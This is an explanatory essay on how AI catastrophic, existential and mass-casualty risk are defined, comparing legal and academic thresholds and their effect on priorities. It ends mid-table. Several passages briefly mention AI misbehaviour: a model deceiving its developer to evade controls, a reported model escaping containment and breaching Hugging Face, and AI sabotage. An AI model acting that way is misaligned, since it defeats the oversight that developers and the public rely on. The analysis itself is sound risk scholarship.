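# Existential, Catastrophic and Mass-Casualty Risk: How Blurred Definitions Shape AI Safety Priorities

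## The terms and the numbers attached to them

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), "catastrophic risk" is the usual name for the chance that an AI system will contribute to very great harm, but definitions differ on how great the harm must be. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law on the most capable AI models, was enacted in September 2025. The statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses the term for far larger harms. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing dangerous AI, applies the term to the most severe potential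 harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic adds in a footnote that it uses the term in its plain meaning and handles SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents.

The footnote suggests that Anthropic's staff know the difference, but it is less clear that everyone else does. The word appears in statutes, forecasts, grant descriptions and headlines, and readers may carry its meaning from one to another. If that happens often enough, researchers could work on the wrong problems, donors could fund work they did not intend to support, and regulators could act too early or too late. But the blurring may do little harm, because people get by with vague words in most fields, and some of the work that would prevent fifty deaths might also prevent fifty million.

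### From hazard to harm

Risk analysts distinguish between a hazard, an event and a consequence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) takes its definitions of these terms from international standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, an event is a change in circumstances, and a consequence is the event's effect on things people care about. Risk is formally the "effect of uncertainty" on objectives. In practice, it means which events might happen, how likely they are and how bad they would be. In one of Chin's examples, the hazard is a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon, the event is the weapon's release, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

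A threshold is a number or condition at which someone records an event, must assess a risk or may step in. It can apply to the hazard, the event or the consequence, and California's legislators used all three. As a rough test for the hazard, they limited the law to frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They then listed the events that count: a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The casualty figure applies only to these events, as a test of the consequence.

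Even specialists sometimes write "risk" when they seem to mean the outcome itself. Convergence Analysis, a research group, points to a paper on pandemics in which Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that each pandemic of a certain type had a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Read literally, this means that one such pandemic in ten thousand would create some chance of an existential catastrophe. They probably meant that one in ten thousand would cause the catastrophe. The literal reading makes the danger much smaller, and the sentence alone does not show which meaning they intended.

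### The large categories and the small ones

Extinction risk is the risk that no humans survive. Existential risk is broader. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) describes existential risks as those that "threaten the entire future of humanity". The category includes extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. An unrecoverable collapse of civilisation would qualify, and so would a permanent tyranny, even if billions of people were still alive under it. Convergence Analysis recommends that writers say "extinction" when they mean extinction, but writers on the subject often don't.

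Existential risk is hard to place on a scale of deaths. Chin treats it as a subset of catastrophic risk, which he defines as the risk of several million deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order. That works for an engineered plague but less well for a future in which humanity slowly locks itself into a bad arrangement, nobody dies of it and perhaps nobody notices. Philosophers who disagree about much else in the definition tend to count such cases as existential. A war that killed half of humanity, by contrast, would be existential only if the survivors could never recover.

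Global catastrophic risk is the risk of serious harm on a global scale from which humanity may recover. The term's best-known number comes from Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. They wrote that a disaster with 10,000 deaths would not qualify and one with 10 million would, and they deliberately left the range between those figures vague. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, reported the definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. That is a fair summary, but it makes 10 million deaths look like an approximate threshold, when the book gave it as an example that clearly qualifies.

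The smallest of these categories is the mass-casualty event, which leaves many people dead or injured. The number that counts as many varies by field and is often in the tens. Emergency planners commonly define it relative to capacity, since a bus crash that a large city's hospitals can handle can overwhelm a rural clinic. *General Definitions and Concepts*, the manual of the international disaster database EM-DAT, similarly defines a disaster as a situation that overwhelms local capacity and calls for outside help. Because it is hard to check whether local capacity was overwhelmed, the database also uses countable tests. Under EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, ten deaths are enough for an event to be included.

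AI companies and lawmakers have added some terms. Since 2025, OpenAI has used "severe harm" for outcomes that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Google DeepMind uses the same term without a number. In the European Union's AI Act, "systemic risk" covers large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with no death count. A "critical safety incident" is an event that California and New York require developers of frontier models to report. California's reportable incidents include some that involve a single injury and one kind that involves no injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

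### The cut-offs side by side

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to distribute their probabilities across five levels of harm. The highest level was "catastrophic", and more than 1 million deaths was one way to reach it. The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest between subject experts and forecasters with good track records, set a much higher threshold. A catastrophe had to kill more than a tenth of the population within five years, according to *The Extinction Tournament* on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

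| Number of people | Who draws the line | Name for it | What counts | Money alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | EM-DAT | Disaster | Deaths, including the missing; 100 people affected or an official appeal also suffices | None |
| More than 50 | California, SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk | Deaths and serious injuries in one incident of a listed kind | More than $1 billion |
| 100 | New York, first version of its RAISE Act (2025) | Critical harm | Deaths and serious injuries | $1 billion |
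| Thousands | OpenAI (2025) | Severe harm | Deaths and grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| More than 1 million | Saeri and colleagues (2026) | Catastrophic outcome | Deaths | More than $100 billion |
| 10 million | Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) | Global catastrophe | Deaths | $10 trillion |
| More than a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million | Forecasting tournament (2022) | Catastrophe | Deaths within five years | None |
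| Everyone, or more than 8 billion | Ordinary usage | Extinction | No survivors | None |

The world's population is roughly 160 million times California's figure of 50 people. The expert panel's threshold of a million deaths is near the middle of that range in proportional terms, because it is 20,000 times California's figure and the world's population is about 8,000 times larger again. On the panel's scale, 51 deaths would count only as "substantial", two steps below catastrophic.

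The thresholds also differ in what they count, which can matter as much as the number. California counts serious injuries as well as deaths. In their textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, and their examples include mass unemployment. The tournament used the same fraction but counted only deaths. Time limits also affect what qualifies. Astral Codex Ten notes that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades, so they might fail the five-year test. And because California counts casualties per incident, a model that contributed to a thousand deaths, each in a separate incident, would never reach the state's threshold.

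Dividing each sum in the table by the number of people beside it gives about $20 million of damage per casualty for California's legislators, $1 million per death for Bostrom and Ćirković, $100,000 for the expert panel, and something like $100 million for OpenAI. Nobody was trying to price a life, and property damage is not the same as financial loss in general. But the ratios affect how a purely economic disaster is classified. An autonomous cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property and hurt no one would be catastrophic under California's definition but would fall far short of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Saeri and colleagues warn that the entries on a single level of their own scale may not be equivalent. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in, for example, might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

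### Three ways of mixing the categories

The simplest confusion comes from one word having several cut-offs. The casualty threshold in California's SB 53 changed between drafts, from more than 100 people in an earlier California State Assembly analysis to more than 50 in the Assembly's September 2025 analysis. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives it as "50 or more", which hardly matters, but the summary also changes the structure of the definition. It lists the casualty figure, weapons assistance, unsupervised crime and escape from control as alternatives joined by "or", whereas the statute requires the casualties or damage to arise from an incident of one of the other three kinds. Under that reading, a model that evades its developer's control poses a catastrophic risk even if nobody could get hurt. Confusion over cut-offs is at least easy to detect, because if replacing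 the word with the number ends the disagreement, it was about vocabulary.

A subtler mistake is to treat evidence about a broad category as evidence about its worst part. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the median subject expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median forecaster gave 9% and 1%. The ratio is about three to one for the experts and nine to one for the forecasters, so there is no fixed rate for converting a catastrophe estimate into an extinction estimate. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. A $100 billion loss could meet that definition of catastrophic, so the finding is not a forecast of human extinction.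 People who find extinction far-fetched may also dismiss the risk of a million deaths, but doubting that anything could reach every last settlement is little reason to doubt that something could kill a million people.

People also use smaller events as stand-ins for larger ones. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the panel's results alongside the previous week's news that an OpenAI model had escaped containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The article gave the million-death definition and did not call the breach a catastrophe, but the pairing could lead readers to see the breach as a small example of such a catastrophe.

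Sometimes they would be right to. Anthropic's policy asks for safeguards against sabotage by AI systems that would irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe, and such sabotage might injure nobody at the time. A small event is good evidence about a large one when the two share a hazard and most of the steps leading from it to harm. A model's escape from a test environment is therefore evidence about whether models can escape. It is much weaker evidence about whether an escaped model could kill a million people, because that depends on later steps that the incident never reached. The policy's headline term also extends to existential threats, but its yardstick for the most advanced chemical and biological weapons is whether their effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19, a pandemic that killed millions and from which humanity recovered.

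### What would count as evidence

Mixed-up terms are easy to find, but finding them does not show that they distort priorities. A good test would hold the risks and the facts about them constant, change only the word or the cut-off, and check whether people rank the risks differently. Saeri and colleagues provide partial evidence when they warn that small changes in their scale could push individual risks across the 10% mark. Their published list is therefore sensitive to definitions, but this does not show whether anyone chose different work as a result. A changed ranking would also not always be a sign of confusion. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations has a reason to rank extinction far above a disaster that kills millions, and will deliberately reorder the list when the outcome being assessed changes.

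The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk from AI draws concern or resources away from AI's present harms. It needs to be treated separately from confusion over terms, because attention could shift this way even among people who use every term correctly, and people who confuse the terms could still worry about all the risks.

Good evidence that blurred definitions affect funding would be donors who gave money to prevent extinction and found that it went to smaller disasters, or budgets that grew after a change of label while the projects stayed the same. A broad label on a grant programme is weak evidence, since a project such as better detection of new pathogens may be worth funding at every level of the table.

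The effects of definitions should be easiest to trace in regulation, because legal definitions are supposed to have effects. Evidence would include a real incident that an authority could not act on because it fell outside the wording, or a duty that applied to something legislators never had in mind. The gap between 50 and 100 casualties matters in practice only if an incident or a developer's risk assessment falls inside it. SB 53 also allows developers to set "multiple-tiered thresholds" for dangerous capabilities. A company could therefore assess the risk of 51 casualties and the risk of extinction separately under the same statutory heading, in which case the shared term would cause no harm.

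## What makes a catastrophe existential

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the category by sorting risks by scope, meaning how many people they affect, and intensity, meaning how badly they affect each person. Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity is endurable if the victims can recover or find some way of coping, and terminal if they die or suffer irreversible damage that drastically limits the life they can lead. A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk. A fatal crash is personal and terminal, and so is a life sentence, although the prisoner survives it. Existential risks are both global and terminal, so the definition does not depend on a number of deaths.

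Under Bostrom's definition, a catastrophe is existential if it would either wipe out the intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the loss of potential must be permanent, Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted for a decade as endurable rather than existential. He wrote that both would be extremely horrible, but that humanity could eventually recover.

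Suppose a war kills six billion people and ends industrial civilisation everywhere. The survivors have a 90% chance of rebuilding within a few centuries, and a 10% chance of living as foragers and small farmers for as long as the species lasts. Under the 2002 definition, the collapse is an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never rebuild, so nobody could classify it with confidence on the day the war ended. But before the war, the prospect of it was an existential risk, because the collapse could be permanent. For Bostrom, some subjective probability of such an outcome is enough. He counted the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because some people feared at the time that it would ignite the atmosphere, although this later proved physically impossible.

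### A loose category and a strict one inside it

Bostrom and Ćirković (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, treated existential risks as an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks. They gave the larger category no precise lower cut-off, saying that one did "not appear needful at this stage". That was reasonable because they were arguing that people should study very different dangers together, and none of their reasons depended on an exact number. An asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war would all throw soot and other particles into the atmosphere. In many disasters, much of the damage would come from the breakdown of social order. And people who consider one danger at a time may fixate on whichever has caught the public's attention, or reduce one danger with a policy that worsens another.

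Global catastrophes in this sense have happened many times. Bostrom and Ćirković's examples with more than 10 million deaths include the Black Death, the Spanish flu, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. Humanity recovered each time and had some chance to learn from the experience. An existential catastrophe would leave no such chance, which is one of their reasons for treating these catastrophes as a separate subset. The existential threshold is therefore meant to mark a difference in kind, unlike the lower threshold for a global catastrophe, which is a matter of convenience.

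In his later paper, Bostrom made the strict category stricter about time and more explicit about values. An existential risk now had to be "pan-generational", affecting all or almost all future generations. The extinction had to be "premature", and the lost potential had to be for "desirable" development. By premature he meant before technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve. He then divided existential risks into four classes:

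- Human extinction, before technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- Flawed realisation, in which it reaches maturity in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination, in which it reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

Under this definition, a stable world government that blocked all further technological progress would be a case of permanent stagnation, even if its citizens lived about as well as people do now. Someone who thinks present technology is enough for a good future would not consider this a catastrophe. The disappearance of *Homo sapiens* would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, because Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life originating on Earth. Our descendants could evolve or modify themselves into another species without any catastrophe. He even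 suggests that permanently ruling out such a change might itself be an existential catastrophe.

He is fairly optimistic about recovery from collapse. He writes that one might expect survivors to rebuild even after a global nuclear war, so anyone who proposes a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would not happen. In the invented case, the 10% needs such an explanation.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, shortened the definition of an existential catastrophe to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He does not mention extinction separately because it would destroy that potential anyway. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he gave two examples that people survive: a ruined environment that reduces humanity to foraging forever, and a totalitarian "world in chains". Ord's wording is easier to remember than Bostrom's,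 but it puts more weight on "potential", and neither definition settles how to classify a catastrophe that badly damages potential without destroying it.

### When recovery is unlikely but possible

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, described a totalitarian regime that takes over the world, makes rebellion impossible through mass surveillance and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. If "existential" means extinction, the existential catastrophe is the eruption, which seems wrong because humanity had already lost nearly everything when the regime took over. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem by counting the takeover as the catastrophe.

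Cotton-Barratt and Ord then gave humanity a slight chance of escaping the takeover. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out the kind of event that people worried about existential risk want to prevent. If it is one and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent. They concluded that potential comes in degrees and proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of possible futures, weighted by their probability. A takeover that leaves a 1% chance of escape removes most of it.

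Under the expected-value definition, humanity could suffer several existential catastrophes. The regime's takeover would be one, and the later closing of the last route of escape would be another. Humanity could also recover from an existential catastrophe, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a recovery an "existential eucatastrophe", a sudden large gain in expected value. The familiar claim that humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe, because it cannot recover from one, is therefore only usually true under this definition, whereas for Bostrom it is true by definition.

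### Greaves's choices

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) sets out the decisions that anyone defining the term has to make. She first rejects limiting the definition to extinction, for much the same reasons as other writers, and then asks whether to judge a catastrophe by the loss it actually causes or by the loss one should expect it to cause.

If we judge after the fact, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. The invented collapse then has a 10% chance of being one, depending on its distant consequences. Greaves finds this definition usable but a little strange, because trivial acts can have enormous consequences. Helping a stranger across the road may change whom they meet and which children are born, and one of those children may found a permanent tyranny. Helping the stranger would then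 be an existential catastrophe. Counting only the harm contained in the event itself would exclude such acts, but it would also exclude extinction, since most of the loss from extinction lies in the centuries that follow.

Judged before the fact, what matters is the loss of expected value. Greaves measures the loss against a benchmark, the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. In simplified notation, an event is an existential catastrophe if

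*V*(before) − *V*(event) > α × [*V*(before) − *V*(extinction)]

where each *V* is the expected value of the future under that supposition and α is the "large fraction". She suggests that α could be 90% and that 50% would also be reasonable.

For the collapse, suppose that extinction has a value of 0, that the expected value before the war was 100, and that hardly anyone had seen the war coming. If rebuilding restores everything and failing to rebuild is about as bad as extinction, a 90% chance of recovery leaves an expected value of 0.9 × 100 = 90. This is a loss of one tenth, so the collapse is not an existential catastrophe at either level of α. The chance of recovery would have to fall below 50% to meet the lower threshold, or below 10% to meet the higher one.

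These results depend on what "recovery" means. If the rebuilt civilisation could expect a future only half as good, perhaps because it had used up the resources that made expansion possible, the collapse would leave 0.9 × 50 = 45. The loss would then be 55%, which is existential if α is 50% but not if α is 90%. People could agree on the 90% chance of recovery and still disagree about whether the collapse is existential.

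Greaves next asks whether "potential" offers anything that expected value does not. If potential means the best future still possible, the collapse does not reduce it, because full recovery remains possible. But neither does a dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow, which Greaves thinks any good definition must count as an existential catastrophe. Ord also considered defining potential as the expected value if humanity takes the best course open to it. Greaves objects that people worry about lasting dictatorships precisely because they do not expect humanity to act well under them, so assuming good behaviour excludes the cases that matter. She concludes that the best reading of "potential" is expected value.

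That conclusion relies heavily on the 1% case. Someone could answer that the dictatorship has a 99% probability of being an existential catastrophe, and that the outcome will settle whether it is one. Greaves acknowledges that the after-the-fact definition implies this. It seems a perfectly good way to talk, and it keeps the ordinary meaning of "permanent". The disadvantage is that people living under the regime could not say without qualification that an existential catastrophe had happened.

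An expected-value definition must also specify which kind of probability it uses. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind, whereas Greaves leans towards evidential ones, meaning the probabilities that a person's evidence supports. The choice matters when people are reasonably mistaken. Suppose the war has also permanently ruined the world's soil, but the survivors have no sign of this and still have good reason to put their chance of rebuilding at 90%. With objective probabilities, the war was an existential catastrophe whether or not anyone knows it, because the chance of recovery is close to zero. With evidential probabilities, the verdict depends on how one describes the event. On the survivors' evidence, "the collapse" removes only a tenth of expected value, but "a collapse that permanently ruins the soil" would remove almost all of it.

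Now suppose the survivors test the soil and learn the truth. Their expectations plunge, but the test did no harm. If one simply updates on the news, which philosophers call conditioning, the discovery itself qualifies as an existential catastrophe. Greaves avoids this with counterfactual imaging, which means working out what would follow if the discovery were made to happen while everything that does not depend on it stayed the same. The soil would be no worse, so the discovery counts only as evidence of a catastrophe.

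Objective chances would handle the soil test more simply, but Greaves points out that if the laws of physics are deterministic, the future that actually happens has a probability of 1 all along, and no event can change that. One would then need chances in the everyday sense, in which a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and someone would have to choose the level of description at which to measure them. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities but admits that her case for them is not decisive.

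Greaves's last choice is whether the loss must be permanent. She considers a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of them in torment, and then dies, after which life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could equal that of extinction, but it would be over by 2200. She regards the case as unrealistic and adds a condition to exclude it. Her preferred definition is an event that causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". The word "permanent" seems to bring back some of the trouble that expected value was meant to remove, because if humanity escapes a dictatorship, its victims have not suffered a permanent loss in every sense. Elsewhere she describes such a case as a catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe.

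Most of these disagreements concern unusual cases, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord say the definitions usually classify events the same way. The disputed cases could still affect priorities, because they include collapse without recovery and lasting tyranny.

### Why deaths do not measure it

The invented war kills six billion people, but it is probably not existential under most of these definitions. The same is true of a plague that kills billions but leaves the survivors their knowledge and institutions. A permanent dictatorship, by contrast, might be existential while killing very few people, especially if its surveillance is good enough to stop resistance before it begins.

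*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) treats existential catastrophe as three endpoints that can overlap. The first is human extinction. The second is irreversible collapse, in which people survive but permanently lose the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation. The third is permanent disempowerment, in which people permanently lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, though they may remain healthy and prosperous. The paper describes a state of the world by three separate quantities, for biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency, and does not combine them into a score. Mortality bears mainly on survival, with less bearing on capacity and possibly none on agency.

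Whether a loss is permanent depends on what people can still do about it, so it could not be determined even from a complete description of the world on a given day. Two disasters with the same death toll could lead to very different futures if one destroyed the knowledge needed for rebuilding and the other did not. Forecasters still need something they can count, and deaths are useful evidence because a society that has lost most of its engineers and farmers will presumably find it harder to recover.

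Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that a low estimated chance of recovery does not make a collapse irreversible. This conflicts with the expected-value definitions. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call a regime with a 1% chance of escape an existential catastrophe from the day it took power. Sienicki and Sienicki would say that it is very likely to become one, and that anybody who claims it already is one must explain why no realistic means of restoration remains.

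Under their approach, the existential risk from a given catastrophe is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the probability of reaching at least one of the endpoints once it has happened. If the invented war had a 5% chance of occurring, and failure to rebuild were the only endpoint it could lead to, it would contribute 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. The total risk also includes the probability of existential outcomes that involve no such catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of human control. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against dropping that term unless one assumes that its probability is zero.

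### Slow routes

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks that most writing about AI has neglected gradual routes to existential catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes between two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, existential risk from AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events, typically the actions of a superintelligent system, that end humanity or ruin its prospects beyond recovery. On the accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions gradually wear down society's resilience until a further shock "triggers unrecoverable collapse". Her examples include misinformation, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy, malicious use of AI, and damage to political and economic stability. Researchers usually classify these as ethical or social risks rather than existential ones.

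She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but their combined effect may be irreversible. If she is right, nobody can sort today's harms into ordinary and existential by how bad each one is.

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) broadly accept Bostrom's account of the outcomes to avoid, but argue that existential risk researchers have looked too narrowly for single events that could cause them. They model risk as a product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that make a society more likely to succumb. A society with failing institutions might not survive a shock that a healthier one would. In one of their examples, anxiety about AI damages international cooperation so badly that governments can no longer deal with pandemics or climate change.

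The best reply to Kasirzadeh accepts that existential catastrophes can develop slowly but still separates them from other catastrophes. "Existential" describes where a process ends, not how fast it gets there. Bostrom's 2002 paper already included a class called "whimpers", in which a civilisation evolves "gradually but irrevocably" towards losing almost everything of value. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise accept that people could lose control through many small, individually reasonable acts of delegation, but they call the result existential only if people can no longer reverse it. Kasirzadeh's own hypothesis ends in a collapse without recovery, so it counts as existential by the same standard that applies to an asteroid impact.

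She does have a fair complaint about wording. She quotes Ord's view that an existential catastrophe is a "single decisive event", as opposed to a combination of events that is bad in sum. Definitions built around events can miss losses that accumulate. Seventy setbacks that each remove 1% of the remaining expected value together remove slightly more than half, yet none comes near the threshold. One can treat the whole series as a single event, though it may be hard to say when it began. The version of Greaves's definition that uses objective chances handles this better because it compares expected value at two dates, so gradual losses over a century could qualify even if no single year's loss did.

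The reply does not refute her objection to sorting research topics in advance. Work on misinformation might reduce existential risk, while work on superintelligence might not. But a possible route to existential catastrophe is weak evidence that a particular harm is following it, since societies repair themselves and many disruptions fade. Kasirzadeh leaves it to other research to determine where the critical thresholds lie. Someone who wants to call biased lending algorithms an existential risk would have to identify what the algorithms are damaging, show that the damage builds up faster than people repair it, and explain why nobody could later rebuild what was lost.

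## How the category changes the ranking of priorities

The boundary around existential catastrophe matters little unless such a catastrophe is far worse than the largest disaster short of one. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gave the classic argument that it is. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

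Parfit's reason was that extinction would also eliminate humanity's future. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If its whole possible history were a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. Survivors of the war that killed 99% of people might still have the rest of that history. Parfit expected agreement from classical utilitarians, who would count the lost happiness, and from people who care little about total happiness but value science, art and moral progress, since the highest achievements in these probably lie ahead. Matthew Rendall of the University of Nottingham quotes an estimate that killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than killing 99%. The argument depends on the remaining 1% recovering, and on the non-existence of future people being a great loss,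 which many people deny.

Bostrom turned the thought into a rule of thumb he calls Maxipok, which says that anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. To show what is at stake, he imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, or about 10^16 lives of a century each. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. In a passage quoted in the forum thread *Is existential risk a useless category?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström found this reasoning hard to fault but was still uneasy about it.

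### Two programmes

Suppose a donor can afford only one of two programmes. Programme A cuts the chance of an event that would kill 1 million people by 10 percentage points, say from 20% to 10%. Programme B cuts the chance of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.999%. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected savings are:

- Programme A: 0.10 × 1 million = 100,000 lives
- Programme B: 0.00001 × 8.2 billion = 82,000 lives

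If only people now alive count, A leads by 18,000. B makes up the difference if the loss of future generations is as bad as another 1.8 billion deaths, because 0.00001 × 1.8 billion is 18,000. About 10 billion people will probably be born over the next century. Anyone who gives each of them a fifth of the weight of a living person prefers B, even if they ignore everyone born later.

B overtakes A only because a population can recover from losing a million people but not from extinction. A's victims would also have had descendants, and if a million deaths made every later generation smaller in the same proportion, A would stay ahead of B no matter how many centuries were counted.

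If both programmes come under the heading "catastrophic risk" and are scored by how much they reduce the chance of a catastrophe, A scores 10 points and B scores 0.001, so A looks 10,000 times better. On expected deaths among people alive today, A is only about 1.2 times better, and for most people who care about future generations it is worse. The shared heading can also mislead donors, because a fundraiser could use Parfit's billion years to raise money for "catastrophic risk" and then spend it on A, which does little for the distant future.

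A donor who read the two descriptions would be unlikely to make either mistake. Both happen when people compare scores or headings that no longer show how severe each outcome is. B's figure is also much less certain than it looks. Nobody could tell a cut of 0.001 points from one of 0.0013, yet at 0.0013 B comes out ahead even if only people now alive are counted.

### The case from people now alive

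Governments already put a money value on small reductions in people's risk of death. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They propose US measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of such a disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, an American's chance of dying in one would be at least five in nine. The measures would therefore cut each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, saving an expected 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million.

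At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the package passes the test even without counting the benefits to future generations.

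The weakest number is the 0.1 points, which they defend mainly on the grounds that it is easy to reach. Under their other assumptions, the package stops paying for itself below about 0.06 points, so the margin is not large. They consider 0.5 points a better estimate, and with less cautious values for life and time, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. The pandemic measures have firmer support because the calculation doesn't require forecasting anything unprecedented. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of another pandemic that bad by 0.2 points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost.

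Shulman and Thornley also think that the argument from future generations "overshoots". A government that adopted it would have reason to impose extreme burdens on living people for tiny reductions in existential risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and would presumably be voted out.

Cost-benefit analysis also makes the order of A and B less important. If the million deaths would be spread evenly around the world, A saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation and B saves 3,300. At $7 million per life, before discounting, those benefits are worth about $28 billion and $23 billion. If A and B cost $5 billion each, a government that follows the test pays for both without having to rank them, while a foundation with only $5 billion has to choose.

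The ranking changes most clearly for nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's estimates of about a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century and a 0.1% chance of a nuclear existential catastrophe. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a good way to save people alive today but a less efficient way to reduce existential risk. With a fixed budget, someone concerned mainly with the distant future would move money from nuclear war to AI and pandemics. Shulman and Thornley expect the gain from this shift to be small, because a cost-benefit policy would already have funded the best work on AI and pandemics. They add that a nuclear war could leave humanity more vulnerable to later dangers, which the 0.1% estimate doesn't include.

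Refuges are another exception. A bunker for a few thousand people would save hardly anyone now alive, but its occupants might rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges from what citizens are willing to give for moral reasons. If each American were willing to contribute $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year.

Their argument that the two approaches nearly coincide also depends on diminishing returns. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The existential risk is then 1%. Safer research might halve the first chance, and early detection might halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but whichever comes second removes only a quarter of a point. Once governments have paid for the measures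 that pass an ordinary test, less risk remains for the more expensive ones to remove.

### How much future there is to lose

Bostrom's enormous figures depend on humanity having a long future, which the philosopher David Thorstad points out is unlikely if the risk of extinction is high. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a simple model in which each century of human life has value *v* and carries the same extinction risk *r*, and nothing has value after extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only as much as four centuries of human life.

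Removing all of this century's risk would gain only *v*, the value of one more century, because the next century would be as dangerous as before. An action that lowers this century's risk by a fixed amount *f*, as Programme B does, gains *fv*/*r*. A given reduction is therefore worth less if we expect later centuries to be more dangerous, which is the opposite of what most people would expect.

Thorstad considers several assumptions that might preserve the astronomical figures. Assuming that later centuries are more valuable raises the figures, but they are still not astronomical if risk is high. Even if value grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century is worth less than five times the present century. The most promising assumption is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level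 if humanity survives. Thorstad thinks this hypothesis lacks good support.

The two programmes show how much this matters. The table treats a century as 10 billion lives and assumes that the population fully recovers from a million deaths.

| Who counts, and how long humanity lasts | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 100,000 lives | 82,000 lives |
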